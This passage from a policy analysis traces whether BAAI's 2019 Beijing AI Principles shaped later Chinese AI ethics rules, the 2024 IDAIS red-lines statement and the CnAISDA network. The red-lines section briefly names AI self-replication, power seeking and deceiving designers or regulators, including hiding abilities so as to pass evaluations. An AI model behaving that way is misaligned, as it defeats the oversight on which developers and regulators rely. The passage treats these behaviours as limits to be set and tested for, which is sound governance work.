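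In earlier work, Sheehan traced China's first binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, to official worries about online content, a different problem from the one in BAAI's long-term clause. In 2025, he and Singer still considered political control of content the "core driver" of binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. BAAI's influence is therefore more likely to be found in the non-binding texts, which have the least effect on what companies do.

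Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who studied China's AI safety institutions for Carnegie, write that concern about catastrophic risk entered policy in 2021. If they are right, BAAI's clause had no immediate effect when it was published two years earlier, though it may have had a delayed one. Concern has been uneven since then. In 2025 a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as only a medium-to-low priority. That ranking is not government policy, but it would be surprising if the Beijing AI Principles had put the subject firmly on the official agenda in 2019.

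The best argument for the Principles' influence on the Norms is that some of the same people may have been involved with both. If Zeng and Huang were still active on the Expert Committee in 2021, at least two of the Norms' readers knew BAAI's text very well. They could have helped to keep controllability, harmony between people and machines, and the warning about monopolies in the committee's vocabulary.

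This argument works only for the ideas that the committee kept. Zeng had been calling for research on AGI since 2018, so the committee had a member who could have suggested it, which makes its absence from the Norms more significant. After 2021, other bodies also took over the main work. MOST had backed both BAAI and the committee, but the industry ministry led the review measures, and bodies under the internet regulator issued Framework 2.0. MOST kept a coordinating role in science ethics, and the framework's contributors included leading research laboratories and universities, so people who knew the 2019 text may well have taken part, though this is a much looser connection than having two members on a committee of seven.

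### How far the 2026 measures narrow the gap

In 2021 MERICS found a gap between China's AI ethics principles and what companies and the state did in practice. The Ethical Norms could do little to close it because they included no means of enforcement and no penalties. The review measures change this by requiring institutions to register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and to report every year. Violators face penalties under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. Geopolitechs compares the result to the continuous supervision of medicines and medical research.

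A company's own committee still makes the first decision on a project, and usually the only decision if the project is not on the list. Under Article 26, expert review may also be unnecessary for products that already go through registration, filing or licensing that takes ethics into account. The article names generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, which probably include many of the most widely used AI products in China. For these products, the older system of content regulation could replace review by outside experts.

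Implementation of the measures has only just begun. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme in regions that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. Two state-linked institutes plan standards for risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills, and AI Safety in China expects such details to determine how much the measures achieve. The Beijing News (2026) reported that in late August the ministry was still organising trial reviews in several cities.

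## BAAI's safety work and the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines

BAAI published the 2019 principles, so any lasting effect they had would most likely appear in its own later work. The institute remained interested in AI safety, and in March 2024 it helped host a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI. But other institutions have since taken the lead in Chinese work on AI safety.

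### BAAI after 2019

The "Harmony and Cooperation" clause of the principles had recommended cooperation between countries, and Zeng soon acted on it. In 2020, while he was running BAAI's ethics research centre, he published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three other researchers. The paper argues that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East Asia and the West, and real disagreement over values less of it, than people often suppose. It also argues that countries can agree on practical measures while disagreeing about abstract principles. However, it is about ethics and governance in general and does not begin the research on AGI that BAAI had called for.

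The partnership with Cambridge outlasted Zeng's work at BAAI. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) names Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh as joint leaders of a safety programme, but lists Zeng as dean of a different body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). BAAI had a smaller part, with one person, Bu Yuyan, among the contributors to the programme's late 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The contributors include people who only commented on the text, so this listing is weak evidence of a BAAI research effort.

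BAAI also evaluates AI models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, name it as one of three Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Some of the three institutions' tests look for outputs the government considers harmful to China's image, and others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues do not say which kind BAAI runs, and they warn that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This work concerns existing models, whereas the 2019 clause was about future ones.

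BAAI's annual conference has probably done more for the discussion of advanced AI. In June 2023, Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day forum there on safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. At the conference a year later, Chinese and Western panellists discussed safety, and comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark led several of the Chinese panellists to welcome the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues consider this the first sign that China might set one up.

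Safety was apparently much less prominent when BAAI presented its work to the government. Premier Li Qiang visited the institute around the time of the annual legislative session in March 2024. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the public materials on that visit and a similar tour by the head of China's economic planning agency contained only one brief reference to AI safety, on a slide that BAAI had prepared for Li. BAAI may have said more about safety in private.

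### The Beijing meeting of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted the second in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, in partnership with BAAI.

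On the first day the participants discussed research and regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, who had sent advice to the national committee in 2019. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic but does not name any of them. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception.

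Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, 13 of whom worked in China. Three led BAAI: its founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, its chairman Huang Tiejun and its director Wang Zhongyuan. Zeng signed too, but as head of a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Other signatories included Xue Lan, who had chaired the Expert Committee in 2019, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The Turing Award winners Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton also signed.

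The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
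- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross one by training a model with the ability, even if the model never used it. The deception line also helps keep tests for the other lines reliable, since a model that can hide its abilities could pass any evaluation. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the limits. The signatories accepted that someone still had to turn the lines into measurable tests, and they described the list as incomplete.

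The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National rules would follow a common global standard, and countries would have to pass an international audit of those rules to access global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. The statement does not specify the thresholds or who would carry out the audit.

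The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend "at least one third" of their AI research and development budgets on safety. (Concordia AI's summary slightly overstates this as "over one-third".) Speaking for himself in a round table published on 26 March, Zhang Hongjiang proposed a much lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent. He gave the risk of human extinction from AI as his reason, and said that makers of nuclear power equipment spend 95 per cent of their research budgets on safety. He also wanted every future model to undergo safety certification. His concern seems genuine, but he may have thought one third was unrealistic, or signed a compromise text without agreeing with every number in it.

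The statement does not bind anyone. Its signatories included Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which was notable because neither had previously expressed major concerns about such risks. But Li signed in a personal capacity, and Concordia AI points out that neither company committed to any concrete measure.

The statement's Chinese title is 北京AI安全国际共识, "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". It doesn't mention red lines, and it puts the city first, as the title of the 2019 principles did. This is weak evidence of a link, because declarations are often named after the place where they are signed. The 2026 IDAIS meeting in London, for example, produced a "London Declaration".

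### From a call for research to named limits

BAAI's 2019 "Long-term Planning" clause encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence but prohibited nothing. The 2024 signatories named five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do. This is a large change, because research on a risk can continue alongside development, while a red line could stop a project. Both texts express concern about AI that surpasses people, but the 2024 statement does not use the unusual 2019 terms "Augmented Intelligence" and "Optimizing Symbiosis".

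The evidence for a link is mostly that the same people and institutions were involved. BAAI was the Chinese partner, and the signatories included its three most senior figures and the lead drafter of the 2019 principles. BAAI had written about superintelligence earlier than most Chinese institutes, which may be why the Safe AI Forum chose it as a partner. But the forum could also have chosen it because Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng had signed the statement at the first dialogue, or because a well-connected institute in Beijing could get officials to attend.

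Most of the statement's contents had more recent sources. The demand for a third of research budgets and the idea that developers must prove their systems safe both came from the first dialogue and from an international paper on AI risks that some of the same scientists published that October. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a report on the first dialogue by CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, quotes Bengio calling on developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying a system.

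The red lines also had recent precedents within China. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li had spoken of red lines that AI must not cross. In February, a month before the meeting, the standards committee TC260 finished a standard on generative AI that mentions deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks. Every red line except power seeking has a counterpart in that standard, although Concordia AI notes that the standard contains no concrete measures against these risks. The signatories could have written the same statement even if BAAI had never published its principles.

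Xue's change of emphasis also suggests that events mattered more than the 2019 text. In 2019 he had spoken of everyday problems such as privacy and deepfakes. In March 2024 he warned of AGI escaping human control and called for international "bottom lines". Concordia AI considered these probably his strongest public statements on safety. Xue had almost certainly known BAAI's text for nearly five years by then, so it is unlikely to have caused the change. More recently, in May 2023, leading Chinese academics, including Zeng, had signed a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and that November China had taken part in the Bletchley summit.

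The statement does not cite the Beijing AI Principles or any other set of AI principles, so the omission alone is weak evidence about whether the Beijing AI Principles influenced it. The same scientists did refer to earlier work when they were building on it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from their next meeting in Venice in September 2024, asks developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". No comparable reference connects the Beijing statement to the 2019 Principles.

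The best explanation is that BAAI helped make the meeting possible and that its leaders already took the subject seriously. The principles may have contributed to their reputation for doing so, but the red lines cannot be traced to the principles.

### CnAISDA and the shift away from BAAI

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a Chinese equivalent. The June 2024 panel at BAAI's conference made this wish public. In July, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. Some people took this as encouragement, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute.

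Zeng was one of the most active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". That is a literal translation of the Chinese name of CnAISDA, the national network that launched in Paris five months later. He clearly knew of the plan early, and Singer and colleagues include him among the notable figures who helped build the network.

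Four of CnAISDA's eight founding members, including BAAI and Tsinghua, had backed the principles in 2019. The other four are Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, and an industrial research centre under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is the most important member. CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number, and one of the university's institutes co-hosted the launch with Qi Zhi. In June 2025 the association did not appear to have its own staff or budget. It mainly represents China abroad and leaves any model testing to its members.

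CnAISDA's launch document contains a passage that strongly resembles the 2024 Beijing statement. In that statement, the IDAIS signatories wanted governments to have visibility into the most advanced AI and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". CnAISDA proposes that the international community keep abreast of the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer, with 分发 ("distribution") in place of "proliferation". Both documents present the two ideas in the same order and share an unusual phrase, and Yao and Xue signed the statement and spoke at the launch. This is much better evidence of borrowing than anything that connects either document to the 2019 principles.

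Zeng's own institute, Beijing-AISI, serves the city much as a national safety institute serves a country, and it seems to evaluate Chinese models. He also founded a Center for Long-term AI, whose name recalls the "Long-term Planning" clause. The center may be the closest thing to an institution that carried the clause forward, but it belongs to Zeng rather than BAAI. It is also unsurprising that he founded it, since he had argued for long-term planning before BAAI published anything on it.

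In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues thought this could make it harder for foreigners to deal with CnAISDA's members.

BAAI's part in IDAIS also shrank. Zhang and Wang signed the Venice statement in 2024, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists no one from BAAI among the signatories of the 2025 Shanghai statement. The Entity List may have contributed to this, although it does not forbid conversation. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese hosts that year were Qi Zhi and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The fifth dialogue was in London, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the University of Oxford as the Safe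 AI Forum's partner. BAAI has therefore co-hosted one of the five dialogues.

BAAI has no leading role in the new work on national standards either. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced an AI safety working group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs, from the national computer emergency response centre, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for testing information security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He sat on the Expert Committee that wrote the national Governance Principles in 2019 and attended the IDAIS dialogue in Shanghai in 2025. Wei Kai, the vice-chair from CAICT, signed the statement from that dialogue. The group therefore has personal links to the national principles and to IDAIS, but these can be explained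 without BAAI.

### Concordia AI's record

Much of what English-language readers know about these events comes from Concordia AI. It compiles databases of Chinese policies, safety papers and dialogues with Western countries, follows what experts and companies say about AI risks, and runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. It also takes part in the field it covers, and its stated aims include building up AI safety in China. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the 2025 Shanghai statement and, according to Concordia AI's transcript, called for international agreement on red lines in a speech at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The organisation discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and it considers its findings objective. Its basic facts are probably reliable, but it has reason to see promise in small signs of Chinese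 interest in safety.

Most of the research is recent, according to Concordia AI's counts. Its 2024 report found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. By April 2026 the monthly figure had reached 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This growth fits the view that interest rose sharply in 2023. However, the 2024 dataset begins in April 2023, so it cannot show whether BAAI's call for research had any effect in the four years before.

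BAAI features little in the 2024 report. Apart from the slide for Premier Li and the 2023 forum, it appears mainly through its leaders' signatures and Zhang's views on funding. Concordia AI credits BAAI with none of the technical papers it highlights and does not mention the Beijing AI Principles. That omission shows little, because the report was an update on events since October 2023 and the Principles date from 2019. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July, according to the index of its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

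The absence of the Beijing AI Principles from Singer and colleagues' history of CnAISDA is more informative. They conducted dozens of interviews, consulted hundreds of Chinese sources and traced worry about catastrophic risk to a few scientists in the late 2010s, when BAAI published the principles. They mention the 2021 Ethical Norms and a different set of principles that Fu Ying developed in 2019. Their profile of Zeng covers his United Nations work, his institute and his signature on the extinction statement, but not the Beijing AI Principles.
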